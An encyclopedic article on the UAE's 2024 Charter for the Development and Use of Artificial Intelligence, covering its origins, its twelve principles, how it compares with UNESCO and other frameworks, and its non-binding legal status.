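# The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence (2024)

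## How the Charter came about

The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence is a policy document of the federal government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It sets out twelve principles for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI), covering subjects such as safety, privacy, algorithmic bias and human oversight, but imposes no legal duties of its own. The Cabinet, chaired by the Prime Minister, approved it on 10 June 2024. The Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications Office (the AI Office) launched it on 30 July 2024 and published the text online as a PDF of about five pages, *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the introduction, the office calls the Charter a "guiding framework to protect the rights of the UAE community".

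### A federation with several layers of law

The UAE consists of seven emirates: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ras Al Khaimah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain and Fujairah. Under Article 3 of the constitution, in the UAE Ministry of Justice's *United Arab Emirates Constitution*, each emirate keeps sovereignty over its own territory in all matters outside federal jurisdiction. The UAE Supreme Federal Council's *Constitutional Amendment No (1) of 2003* (2003) lists subjects reserved for the federal legislature, including labour relations, banks, insurance and the major criminal legislation. A company in Dubai or Sharjah therefore has to follow both federal law and the law of its emirate, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explain in *AI in the UAE* (2025).

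The UAE also has free zones, districts with special rules and exemptions that the authorities use to attract foreign business. The exemptions are broadest in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), which have their own civil and commercial law, although federal legislation on matters of public policy still applies there. The DIFC also issues its own licence for AI companies. A federal statement on AI therefore adds to several existing sets of rules. Individual emirates can also write AI policy before the federation does, as Dubai did when it published its own principles for ethical AI more than five years before the Charter.

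### From the AI Strategy to the AI Ethics Guide

In October 2017, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's Prime Minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the federal UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence (the AI Strategy). Its aims were mostly economic and administrative. The UAE Government's official summary, *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, lists better government performance, first place in AI investment and a new market "with high economic value". It names nine sectors for the technology, including transport, health, space and education. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) presents lower costs as one attraction for governments, with potential savings of 50 per cent from less paperwork and simpler transactions.

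Both accounts also mention a promised law. The ministry wrote about a legal framework for the working relationship between humans and machines, and the official summary includes "a government law on the safe use of AI" under the last of the strategy's five themes. The Charter's opening principle, published seven years later, also covers human-machine ties, but the Charter is a policy document and did not supply the law that the government had announced.

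On 19 October 2017 Sheikh Mohammed named a 27-year-old official, Omar Sultan Al Olama, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. *Sheikh Mohammed announces UAE government reshuffle*, a report in the business magazine MEED, credits him with having led work on the AI Strategy. According to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, he was the world's first minister for AI. His office became known as the AI Office. It took its longer name after July 2020, when the government added the digital economy and remote work to his portfolio. The government merged the office into a new authority in June 2026.

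A much fuller version of the strategy followed the launch. The UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* refers to events of February and March 2018 as past and to the 2019 World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai, as still to come, which places the writing in 2018. It sets a deadline of 2031 for making the UAE one of the leading nations in AI and estimates the extra growth at up to AED 335 billion (dirhams). That figure deserves some caution because it assumes that every industry automates as far as current technology allows.

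One of the strategy's eight objectives is "strong governance and effective regulation". The other seven concern reputation, industry, talent, research, data and the use of AI in services. The governance objective gave the UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, which Latham & Watkins date to February 2018, the task of reviewing national approaches to data management, ethics and cybersecurity. Under the strategy, pilot projects in government and industry would show how AI systems behaved in practice, and the lessons would take the country "beyond abstract statements to useable guidelines for values-driven AI". The documents of 2019 and 2022 come closer to that plan than the Charter does.

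Dubai acted first, when Smart Dubai (2019), the emirate's department for digital services, launched an Ethical AI Toolkit on 8 January 2019. The toolkit was made up of principles, guidelines and a self-assessment tool for developers. The department's director general, Aisha bin Bishr, argued that AI was "not yet mature enough" for fixed rules, but that organisations needed guidance in the meantime and regulators needed to start learning. The department also worried that companies unsure of what the government might later forbid could hold back investment in research. An official text on ethics would reduce that uncertainty and give the public a reason to trust AI systems.

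Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics* sets out four principles: ethics, security, humanity and inclusiveness. The guidelines expand only on ethics, under the headings fair, accountable, transparent and explainable. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, reports in its *U4SSC Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates* that the security principle rules out systems that can autonomously "hurt, destroy or deceive humans", and that the humanity principle calls for a plan for a future of increasingly intelligent AI.

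The international reference point is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), which the General Conference of the United Nations body for education, science and culture adopted on 23 November 2021. Member states apply it "on a voluntary basis". It sets out four values, beginning with human rights and dignity, ten principles, and eleven areas of policy action, including data, gender and health. It says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that a human should make the final determination where a decision is hard to reverse or concerns life and death. It also says that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a member of staff who has the power to correct it. Latham & Watkins count the UAE among the countries that have adopted the Recommendation.

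The AI Ethics Guide, the AI Office's main work on the subject before the Charter, draws on both Dubai's guidelines and UNESCO's Recommendation. The cover of the UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022) is dated December 2022, though ITU lists the guide under 2023 and records that the AI Office produced it with the Dubai AI Lab and with reference to Dubai's guidelines. The guide and Dubai's guidelines open with the same sentence about AI's "rapid advancement and innovation potential". Dubai's text then calls a discussion of ethics "urgently needed", while the guide calls it only "needed". The guide also repeats Dubai's ban on systems that hurt, destroy or deceive humans. It takes a passage on privacy impact assessments almost word for word from UNESCO and lists the Recommendation in its bibliography.

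The guide softens the UNESCO text on surveillance. It opposes AI-driven surveillance only to the extent that it violates standards of privacy and dignity accepted internationally "and/or" in the UAE. The Charter does not mention surveillance.

The guide is more than forty pages long. Its eight principles are that AI systems should be fair, accountable, transparent, explainable, robust and secure, human-centred, sustainable and protective of privacy. It is non-binding and covers only systems that make or inform "significant decisions", such as a company's decision to dismiss an employee. It makes separate recommendations for the organisations that build a system and those that operate it. Operators should tell people when AI has made a significant decision about them and provide a way to challenge it. For "critical" decisions, such as a criminal verdict that carries a life sentence, the guide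 recommends an external audit. The UAE AI Office later supplied a self-assessment tool, as Dubai had done, and stressed in *What is the self-assessment tool for?* that its guidelines are "recommended instead of compulsory".

The Charter added little on method. It has no definitions, no division of tasks between developers and operators, and no procedure for appeals or audits. However, the Cabinet backed it, whereas the guide names the AI Office and the AI and Blockchain Council as the bodies responsible. The Charter also applies to AI in general, with no threshold of significance. Its list of principles changed too. Technological excellence, peaceful coexistence with AI, and compliance with treaties and laws became principles in their own right, while sustainability, a full principle in both the guide and the UNESCO Recommendation, is no longer a separate one.

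### Approval in June, launch in July

On 10 June 2024, at a meeting at Qasr Al Watan, the presidential palace in Abu Dhabi, the Cabinet approved an "Ethical Charter of Development and Use of AI" with twelve principles. The official report, Dubai Protocol's *Chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, UAE Cabinet reviews achievements of Emirates Genome* (2024), covers the Charter in one paragraph, among items on genetic testing, office rentals and railways. Sheikh Mohammed said it would ensure "the highest standards of safety and privacy".

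The paragraph on the Charter comes directly after a framework for digital transformation that the Cabinet adopted "as a guiding policy". The federal laws approved that day appear further down, under legislative affairs, and one of them, on road traffic, includes obligations for self-driving vehicles. So the Cabinet approved a general statement of AI ethics as policy on the same day that it approved rules for one application of AI as law.

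The AI Office launched the Charter seven weeks later, having dropped the word "ethical" from the title. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches AI Charter* reports that the launch took place at the sixth UAE AI Camp, an annual event where thousands of students learn about AI, and suggests that the office kept the text simple to reach the widest possible audience. This would help explain why the Charter is so brief, when the guide that preceded it ran to more than forty pages.

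In a launch statement carried by the business news site Zawya, Al Olama said the Charter was meant to create a "thriving environment" for AI with high standards of safety and privacy, and to increase public trust in AI applications. The minister also wanted to protect the rights of individuals, users and communities, and to work with partners abroad to set standards for the best use of the technology. The larger goal was to make the UAE a global leader in AI. Dubai had also cited trust in 2019, and both times officials presented ethics as a condition for the spread of AI rather than an obstacle to it.

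Sources disagree about the Charter's date because the Cabinet approved it in June 2024 and the AI Office published it in July. Latham & Watkins describes it as "issued in June 2024". Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AI Office Charter for Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, dates the AI Office's adoption of it to 30 July. According to the legal news service DataGuidance, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs announced the launch that day. The PDF's cover is also dated "July 2024", and no page mentions the Cabinet. "Adopted" fits the June decision better, because the AI Office was launching a text that the Cabinet had already approved.

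### Two official versions

The Charter has two official English versions, which contain the same twelve principles but differ in the surrounding text. The PDF's introduction begins with the UAE's ambition to lead the world in the ethical oversight and use of AI, then presents the Charter as a framework to protect rights. A separate note adds that the Charter "aligns with" the AI Strategy. The UAE Government portal's page, dated 30 June 2026, omits the sentence about rights and opens with the aim of achieving the strategy's goals and making the country a global hub for AI, in wording close to the launch statement.

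The portal page also has two lists that the PDF lacks. Seven policy objectives come before the principles:

- ethical and responsible use of AI
- protection of privacy and data security
- a balance between technological advancement and social values
- innovation and economic growth
- awareness of AI and education about it
- transparency and accountability
- a better global standing for the UAE in technology and innovation

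The principles are followed by five expected outcomes, which show the economic purpose more plainly. The government expects more innovation and investment, with gains in efficiency and productivity; better health care and education; more sustainability and environmental protection; more efficient government services; and a higher place for the UAE in global rankings. No outcome concerns fewer biased decisions, fewer accidents or better protection of personal data, although bias, safety and privacy are all among the twelve principles. Environmental protection is an expected outcome but has no principle of its own. The outcomes have no figures or dates, and the only stated measure of success is the rankings, in which a country can rise for reasons unrelated to a charter.

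It is unclear how the government arrived at the twelve principles. The PDF, the portal page, the report of the Cabinet meeting and the launch statement do not name the drafters or mention a public consultation, an earlier draft or outside comments. Officials may well have consulted companies or other ministries without announcing it. More was disclosed about the earlier documents. Smart Dubai named seven public bodies that it had consulted, including the health authority and the telecommunications regulator, and five companies: Microsoft, IBM, Google, Etisalat and PwC. It also invited continuing criticism and planned an advisory board to review the text. The AI Office called its 2022 guide a "collaborative multi-stakeholder effort" but did not list the participants. The Charter is the only one of these UAE ethics texts known to have gone before the Cabinet, yet there is not even a general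 description of who contributed to it.

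## What the twelve principles say

The twelve principles take up just over 400 English words in the UAE AI Office's PDF. Each has a heading and one to three sentences. The table shows the subject and main verb of each principle because it matters who promises to do what.

| No. | Heading | Subject and main verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strengthening Human-Machine Ties | "The UAE aims to enhance" |
| 2 | Safety | "The UAE places great importance on"; "The country encourages" |
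| 3 | Algorithmic Bias | "The UAE aims to address" |
| 4 | Data Privacy | "the privacy of community members remains" |
| 5 | Transparency | "The UAE seeks to create" |
| 6 | Human Oversight | "The Charter emphasizes" |
| 7 | Governance and Accountability | "The UAE adopts" |
| 8 | Technological Excellence | "AI should be"; "The UAE seeks" |
| 9 | Human Commitment | "Human commitment in AI reflects" |
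| 10 | Peaceful Coexistence with AI | "Peaceful coexistence with AI is" |
| 11 | Promoting AI Awareness for an Inclusive Future | "It is essential to create" |
| 12 | Commitment to Treaties and Applicable Laws | "The UAE emphasizes" |

The UAE is the grammatical subject of seven of the twelve principles, and most of the verbs express an ambition or an attitude. A state can meet a commitment to "seek" transparency without achieving it. Developers, companies and government departments are never the subject, so someone who runs an AI business learns what the state wants but has to work out what that means for the business. Pinsent Masons' *UAE launches AI charter with focus on human wellbeing* advised businesses to "evaluate the applicability of the principles", which is sensible because the charter does not address them directly.

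Stronger words appear mostly in dependent clauses. "Ensuring that all AI systems comply with the highest safety standards" would be a demanding promise on its own, but the Charter attaches it to the statement that the UAE "places great importance on safety". The Charter never uses "must" or "shall", and it uses "should" only once, where AI "should be a beacon of innovation". The UAE Government's earlier AI Ethics Guide is more direct and therefore clearer ("We will make AI systems fair"), but neither document is binding. The analysis here uses the English text, and the Arabic verbs may be stronger or weaker, so small differences, such as that between "aims" and "seeks", deserve little weight.

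Some commentary credits the Charter with more than it contains. Aletihad's *Responsible innovation at heart of UAE's AI Charter, says academic expert* (2024) reports comments by Ahmed Al-Durra, a professor at Khalifa University. The newspaper article says the Charter mandates that AI systems prevent biased results, encourages citizens to join discussions about AI, and promotes regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for testing new technology. The PDF does not mandate the prevention of biased results, and it does not mention public participation or sandboxes.

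### Protection from harm

Principle 2 calls for the "highest safety standards" but does not identify any. Standards for driverless cars measure different things from standards for tools that read medical scans, and where two standards compete, someone has to decide which is higher. Digital Policy Alert lists the Charter under "Testing requirement", although the principle does not include or require any tests.

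Under principle 2, on safety, the UAE "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks". Every system poses some risk, and the Charter sets no threshold above which an operator should act. Suppose a hospital finds that its scanning software misses one tumour in fifty. The hospital could withdraw the software, retrain it or keep using it with a warning to doctors. The principle leaves that choice to the operator, even if withdrawal would cost it money. The UNESCO Recommendation goes further by calling for risk assessment wherever harm may occur. It also distinguishes safety from security, meaning protection against deliberate attack. The Charter's safety principle does not cover security.

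Algorithmic bias is a pattern of errors or outcomes that puts one group at a disadvantage. It often arises because the training data reflect past discrimination or contain too few examples from that group. Principle 3, the longest of the twelve, covers bias briefly before turning to broader goals, including access for everyone, respect for "individual differences" and "equal technological benefits". It does not list the characteristics that should not affect a decision. UNESCO's list includes gender, religion, disability and national origin. *From Vision to Validation* (Albous and Anouze, 2025) identifies large expatriate populations as a distinctive feature of the Gulf, which makes national origin especially relevant there. Unlike the Charter, UNESCO also calls for an "effective remedy" for people whom a biased system has harmed.

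Deciding what counts as fair is also difficult. If 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in one group and 60 in the other would repay it, a perfectly accurate system approves those 80 and 60. If the bank instead approves 70 from each group, it turns away at least ten people who would have repaid and lends to at least ten who will not. Each outcome is fair by one common definition and unfair by another. "Equal technological benefits" may favour equal approval rates, while respect for individual differences may favour accuracy.

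*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 sets of AI guidelines and found that some define fairness as opportunity for all and others as the absence of unjust harm. Principle 3 includes both ideas.

Data privacy concerns people's control over who collects information about them and what happens to it. Principle 4, a single sentence, calls privacy "a top priority", "in line with the UAE's stance on privacy rights", but does not explain that stance. It does not cover consent, how long an organisation may keep data, or a person's right to see and correct a record. UNESCO covers every stage from collection to deletion and expects a legitimate aim and a valid legal basis, such as informed consent. The UAE's detailed rules are in its data protection law.

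### Control and answerability

Transparency can mean telling people that an AI system is in use, describing how it works in general, or explaining a particular decision. Principle 5 aims at "a clear understanding of AI and how systems operate and make decisions", but does not specify whose understanding. A public information film about machine learning would arguably satisfy it. However, a person whose loan application has failed needs the reasons for that decision, and an auditor may need the system's records or code. UNESCO provides for giving reasons to the person affected, and envisages that developers may have to share code or datasets where AI seriously threatens human rights.

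A modern AI model produces its answers from a vast number of learned numerical values, and even its developers often cannot trace why it gave a particular answer. The AI Ethics Guide allowed for this with a promise to make systems "as explainable as technically possible". The Charter has no such qualification, and no advice on whether an organisation should use a system it cannot explain.

Human oversight means that a person can check what a system does and stop or overrule it. The check can come before a decision takes effect, while the system is running, or afterwards. Principle 6 refers to the "irreplaceable value of human judgment" and says oversight is meant to correct "any errors or biases that may arise". This wording suggests review after the event, though it does not exclude approval beforehand. The Charter does not specify who the overseer is, what training that person needs or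 whether they have the authority to reject the system's answer. A clerk who approves 500 recommendations a day without time to read them would be an overseer in name only. UNESCO adds that responsibility must always be traceable to a person or an existing legal entity.

Governance is the set of rules and roles through which an organisation controls its AI systems. Accountability means that someone has to answer for the results. Under principle 7, the UAE takes "a responsible and proactive stance" on both, but the principle does not specify who answers to whom, or what happens if they fail. If a diagnostic tool harms a patient, those responsible could include the company that built the model, the supplier that adapted it, the hospital and the doctor. UNESCO ties liability to each party's role and recommends audits, impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers. In the Charter, transparency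 is meant to improve accountability (principle 5) and accountability is meant to ensure transparent use (principle 7), but neither principle provides a mechanism.

Principle 12, the shortest at 20 words, stresses compliance with "international treaties and local laws" but names no treaty or law. "Local" could mean federal, emirate or financial free zone law. The heading's phrase, "applicable laws", is clearer because it covers all three. Those laws are binding whether or not the Charter mentions them.

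### National and social aims

Principle 1 calls for a "harmonious and beneficial" relationship between people and machines. It puts "human well-being and progress" first in all AI development, treating the two as if they always went together. But a company that replaces half its staff with software may raise national output while making those workers' lives worse, and the Charter does not mention employment.

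Principle 9, "Human Commitment", covers what other guidelines usually call human-centred AI, the idea that technology should serve people's interests and values. Corrêa and colleagues call human-centredness a "catch-all" category. The description fits principle 9, which combines the public good, well-being, human values and "fundamental rights". It does not list those rights or specify whose values prevail when people disagree.

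Principle 10 is about "peaceful coexistence" with AI. The phrase is more often used of states or communities, and UNESCO writes of coexistence between humans, other living beings and the natural environment. The Charter's aim is for technology to improve people's lives "without compromising human security or fundamental rights". This could cover robots that work beside people, future systems that people struggle to control, or weapons, though the Charter does not mention weapons. In *A new charter for artificial intelligence in the United Arab Emirates*, Ashraf Keshk, a research fellow at the Bahraini think tank Derasat, expects the principles to reinforce the UAE's use of AI in the security and military sectors. This is one outside analyst's view, but nothing in principle 10 contradicts it.

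Principle 8 defines technological excellence as being among the best in the world at developing and applying AI. It describes the global leadership, competitiveness and better quality of life that the country hopes to gain from AI, while most of the other principles describe how AI should treat people. It includes no measure of excellence and no guidance for developers when the most advanced system available is also the least tested.

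The heading of principle 11 refers to awareness, but the text is about access. The Charter promises "equitable access" for "all segments of society" without discussing price, language or disability. Awareness means knowing what AI can do and where it fails, and people can have access to a chatbot without realising that it sometimes invents facts. The UAE Government's portal page describes the Charter as covering both awareness and access, but its text for principle 11 is the same as the PDF's. UNESCO's corresponding principle is about education, digital skills and training in AI ethics, so that people can make informed choices and resist undue influence.

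### Where the principles conflict

The Charter has no rule for resolving conflicts between its principles, and their numbering does not appear to be a ranking. UNESCO acknowledges that its own principles can conflict. It recommends judging each case in context and says any limit on a human right must be lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

Principle 4 is a single sentence that contains a conflict. It describes data as "essential for AI development" and privacy as "a top priority", which allows for other top priorities. A resident might, for example, give one ministry details of their income to claim a benefit, and a second ministry might want to use those records to train a fraud detection system. The extra data would probably make the system more accurate, but the resident supplied it for a different purpose. An official could quote the first half of the principle to support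 the project or the second half to oppose it.

The case is close to current policy. In April 2026 the Cabinet approved a data-sharing policy for government services, under which public bodies collect data once and use it "securely across entities". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the policy extends to the private sector and safeguards privacy. Strict access rules may well make both possible, but the Charter does not provide them.

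Protecting privacy can also make it harder to ensure fairness. An employer that wants to know whether its hiring software disadvantages women or people of a certain nationality needs data on applicants' sex and nationality. If it collects as little personal information as possible to protect their privacy, it can't detect the bias. Transparency has a similar drawback, because a full description of how a fraud detector works would help people evade it.

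Human oversight is harder with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. At the same meeting in April 2026, the government announced that it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Sheikh Mohammed said that AI models could now "run an independent series of actions without human intervention". Ministers and directors general will be judged partly on how fast they make the change, which gives them a reason to avoid slow manual checks.

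If an AI agent decides 10,000 permit applications a day and an official needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes more than 800 hours of work a day, or over 100 officials on eight-hour shifts. Checking one in a hundred takes about one official. But if the agent wrongly refuses one applicant in 200, it makes 50 such mistakes a day, and the sample will catch one every two days on average. Sampling can still reveal a recurring fault, which engineers can then correct for everyone, but it does little for the individual applicant, who needs a way to complain.

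Principle 6 is compatible with either arrangement. UNESCO is more helpful because it accepts that people may hand over control in limited contexts, provided that humans make that decision and keep final responsibility. The UAE's plans have elements of this. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) describes agents that make decisions and carry out "authorised tasks", with human support "when needed", and promises clear governance frameworks. However, a service could support a confused user without supervising the agent. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) reports that the approach prioritises human oversight and that officials remain responsible.

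Governments still have to turn that responsibility into working rules. Gulf News' *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi* lists three they will need: what an agent may do, when a human must approve its actions and how it records its decisions. A roundtable held by the think tank ORF Middle East raised the same concern about balancing efficiency with oversight, and stressed that public-sector systems should remain open to audit. An opinion article in Gulf News recommends the Charter's principles to organisations that adopt agentic AI. A department that took this advice would know that oversight matters, but would still have to set all three rules itself.

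### How the list compares with others

Much of the Charter is conventional. In a 2023 review, Corrêa and colleagues sorted the contents of 200 documents into 17 groups of principles. The five most common were transparency, safety and reliability, fairness, privacy and accountability, and the Charter has a principle for each. Human oversight is also widespread. Corrêa and colleagues summarise an earlier review of 36 documents, which found human control of technology in 69 per cent of them. The 2023 review is now dated, since nearly two-thirds of its documents are from 2017 to 2019. It is also a weak guide to what is normal in the Gulf, because it covered only five languages and Arabic was not among them.

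The Charter's vagueness was also common among the documents in the review. Only 55.5 per cent of them defined the technology they discussed, 2 per cent offered practical tools, and 98 per cent were soft law, meaning guidance that is not legally binding.

Seven of UNESCO's ten principles have a recognisable counterpart in the Charter, if the heading of principle 11 counts as covering awareness. The other three are sustainability (mentioned only in passing, as "sustainable progress"), participation by many groups in governing AI, and proportionality. Proportionality is the most important omission. UNESCO's principle requires an organisation to justify using AI at all and to show that its chosen method suits a legitimate aim. The Charter's principles concern how to develop and use AI well, and none requires an organisation to consider whether a particular task needs it.

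The Charter also omits several themes found in the 2023 review, including children's rights, workers' rights, intellectual property and truthfulness. Truthfulness and workers' rights were among the least common themes worldwide, so their absence is not unusual. But Corrêa and colleagues had already warned that the spread of generative AI made truthfulness more urgent, and the Charter, published the following year, does not address false or misleading output.

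The Charter's most distinctive principles are technological excellence and peaceful coexistence with AI, which match none of the review's 17 groups. The concept closest to technological excellence is technological sovereignty, a country's ability to supply its own technology, which the review groups with freedom and democratic values. A separate principle on obeying the law is also uncommon, as the review treats compliance with regulators as part of accountability.

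The principle of technological excellence looks less out of place beside other Gulf documents. Albous and Anouze compared the national AI strategies of the six Gulf Cooperation Council states, including the UAE, and found that they often put growth and innovation ahead of human agency and control. The strategies widely recognised privacy but gave less attention to benefit to humanity. The Charter gives more space to human concerns, with three overlapping principles on well-being and another on oversight, although it devotes almost twice as many words to technological excellence as to human oversight.

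## Whether the Charter binds anyone

The Charter is not legally binding, because it creates no duty that a court or regulator can enforce and no right that someone can claim. Ignoring its principles is not in itself unlawful, and nobody can fine a company, cancel its licence or sue it under the Charter alone. The same conduct may still be unlawful for another reason. A company whose software leaks customers' details, for example, may be liable under the data protection law.

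Non-binding texts can still matter politically. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries, issues recommendations of this kind. According to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they have no legal force but represent a "political commitment", and governments that adhere to one should do their best to carry it out.

A non-binding text can also gain legal force from how others use it. A ministry can write it into a contract, a regulator can make it a condition of a licence, or a judge can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The duty then comes from the contract, the licence or the judgment. The Charter's legal effect therefore depends on whether anyone has used it in one of these ways, as well as on its wording.

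### Why lawyers treat it as soft law

The Charter does not state that it is non-binding, so readers have to infer its status. The AI Ethics Guide of 2022, by contrast, states that "The guidelines are non-binding". Latham & Watkins call the Charter non-binding, as does *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a study of the UAE for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

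It is safe to infer that the Charter is not legally binding. The AI Office describes it as a "guiding framework", and the government's portal lists its "Policy Objectives". *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, a survey by the international law firm CMS, classes it under guidance, policies and strategic frameworks. The Charter also lacks the usual features of a federal decree-law, such as a number, a date of entry into force and the President's name. Most importantly, it sets no duties for developers or operators, appoints no regulator, fixes no penalties and offers no way to complain.

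The Charter can be compared with the binding and voluntary measures from the June 2024 Cabinet meeting. The road traffic law that ministers approved there sets conditions for granting and suspending driving licences. Dubai Protocol's report of the meeting also mentions a list of 41 penalties for breaches of the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. In contrast, the Cabinet accepted a United Nations code on the protection of tourists as a "guiding manual, with voluntary application of its principles".

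The official report does not call the Charter voluntary, as the Cabinet did the tourism code. This is weak evidence that the Charter is binding, because the tourism code came from an outside body and ministers had a particular reason to explain how far they were accepting it. The traffic law is stronger evidence that the Charter is not binding. It shows the Cabinet using legislation when it wanted to impose duties, and the Charter does not appear among the legislative items.

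### Principle 12 and the UAE's commitments abroad

Principle 12, on compliance with treaties and local laws, is the only one that refers to binding rules, and it adds nothing to them. If a firm in Sharjah trains a model on customer records when the data protection law forbids it, the firm has broken that law, but principle 12 does not create a second offence.

The same applies to Principle 12's reference to treaties. A treaty binds the states that join it, and its effect on companies depends on the treaty and on each country's own law. Principle 12 cannot commit the UAE to a treaty it has not joined or turn a voluntary recommendation into a treaty. What the principle requires for AI in practice therefore depends on what the UAE has agreed to elsewhere.

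The UAE's known commitments on AI are so far voluntary. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) lists the country as taking part in UNESCO's Recommendation and the UN General Assembly's 2024 initiative on AI, neither of which is binding. The UAE also belongs to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose members support the G7's voluntary AI principles.

The same table lists no Gulf state as an adherent to the OECD's AI Recommendation, but its evidence stops in January 2025. Saudi Gazette has since reported that Saudi Arabia has joined. It is less clear whether the UAE has. The UAE was not among the eight non-members that OECD (2024) listed as adherents at the end of 2023. When the UAE signed a wider cooperation agreement with the OECD in February 2026, OECD (2026) stated that the country adhered to four OECD legal instruments, without naming them. The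 AI Recommendation could be one of the four, although the announcement does not mention AI. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists Saudi Arabia, but not the UAE, as a member of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group.

The only binding treaty in the table by Albous and colleagues is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a European human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The convention had 21 signatories after Albania signed in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the UAE is not one of them.

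The convention is not yet in force, judging by the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, whose last recorded change was on 29 June 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and has only one so far, from the European Union, which is not a member state.

The UAE's absence from the convention is weak evidence of its attitude. According to the website of Alain Berset, the Council's secretary general, countries from around the world can join only after the convention enters into force. Until then, only the Council's members, the European Union and the other states that helped negotiate the text can sign it. Data Phoenix's report *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety treaty* lists those other states, which include Canada, Japan,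 Peru and Uruguay but no Gulf country.

### Two claims that it has legal force

Digital Policy Alert's "Testing requirement" label for the Charter seems to reflect the database's categories rather than a binding duty. The database's description of the Charter mentions no test, deadline or authority that would receive the results.

In the October 2025 article that calls the Charter non-binding, Latham & Watkins also writes that a later government document, the International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Stance policy), makes following the UAE's AI standards "a priority of enforcement". The firm then lists the country's main AI documents, including the Charter, the AI Strategy and the AI Ethics Guide. If the firm is right, the government has told its officials to enforce the Charter, which contains no duties.

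The policy is a short public document, the UAE government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), dated September 2024. The Cabinet approved it that October. The text describes the policy as "an extension" of the Charter. It begins with five foreign policy positions. The UAE takes part in international forums on AI, favours transparency and "checkpoints" in AI tools, and supports international alliances to govern AI. It also supports rules that hold states accountable for developing AI intended to harm or destabilise other countries, and it wants to use AI and joint research to promote peace.

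Six principles follow, with initials that spell ACCESS:

- advancement, meaning home-grown AI tools, research funding and data centres
- collaboration with other countries on research and standards
- community, which covers equal access to AI and training for residents
- ethics, including transparency
- sustainability, including the energy that data centres use
- safety, which is mostly about cybersecurity and international standards

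Sustainability, which the Charter had dropped as a separate principle, was back within two months.

No passage in the policy makes adherence to the Charter, or to any other standard, an enforcement priority. The closest is the position on checkpoints, which would enable governments to "ensure compliance with ethical standards" and to hold violators accountable. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of the policy, *Cabinet approves UAE's stance on AI Policy to reinfore its global leadership* (2024), says more forcefully that the checkpoints enable governments to "enforce ethical standards". Latham & Watkins may have taken the idea from there, but the summary is loose and lists the UAE's support for alliances twice. Both versions describe features that the UAE would like AI tools to have so that governments in general can supervise them, but neither identifies a UAE authority or a standard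 for it to enforce.

On the published English text of the policy, the firm's claim is wrong. The passage on ethics does not mention the Charter and relies on the AI Ethics Guide, which is expressly non-binding. The firm's reading has some merit, because the policy's stated purpose goes beyond foreign affairs and includes setting out principles for the development and governance of AI within the UAE. Officials may also have instructions that the government has not published.

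### Influence without enforcement

Latham & Watkins (2025) and Ray and colleagues (2026) reviewed how the UAE governs AI, and neither reported a fine, licence decision or court judgment based on the Charter. Ray and colleagues conclude that the country's ethical frameworks set clear expectations but "lack enforcement mechanisms, limiting their practical reach". Neither team searched court records or government contracts, though, so a ministry could have put the Charter into its tender documents without either team noticing.

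The law firm Latham & Watkins writes that a 2023 government guide to generative AI in the media, which is also non-binding, influences policymaking, regulators' priorities and public procurement. The firm makes no such claim for the Charter.

When the Charter came out, Zil Rehman, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, advised businesses to "give effect to" it. Rehman also noted that it did not explain how it would be enforced or what the penalties would be, and expected "further developments" in the foreseeable future. Almost two years later, the UAE government's portal page on the Charter, dated 30 June 2026, still included no enforcement mechanism.

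Rehman also mentioned a seal of approval for AI businesses, which the government had planned as part of the AI Strategy. A seal could give companies a commercial reason to follow ethical principles without any new law. But the government would need criteria that an assessor could check, and the Charter has none.

Khaled Alnuaimi, an AI specialist in the UAE's National Experts Programme, gives the most favourable account of the Charter's influence. In an interview with Ghaith (2026) for *Behind UAE's AI growth is a governance model built to safeguard ethics*, he accepted that the Charter was non-binding but called it a "national ethical reference point" for regulation in the public and private sectors. He added that individuals should also apply the country's AI principles, particularly when sharing digital content.

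Alnuaimi is well placed to know how officials use the Charter, but he may not be a detached observer. Ray and colleagues cite an interview with a Khaled AlNuaimi, apparently the same person, as their source for a figure from the AI Office. The article also gives no example of a regulator that has relied on the Charter or a company that has changed a product because of it. The Charter could still be useful as a reference point. If two ministries drafting separate rules both started from its twelve headings, their rules would be easier to compare, though the ministries would have to write the content themselves.

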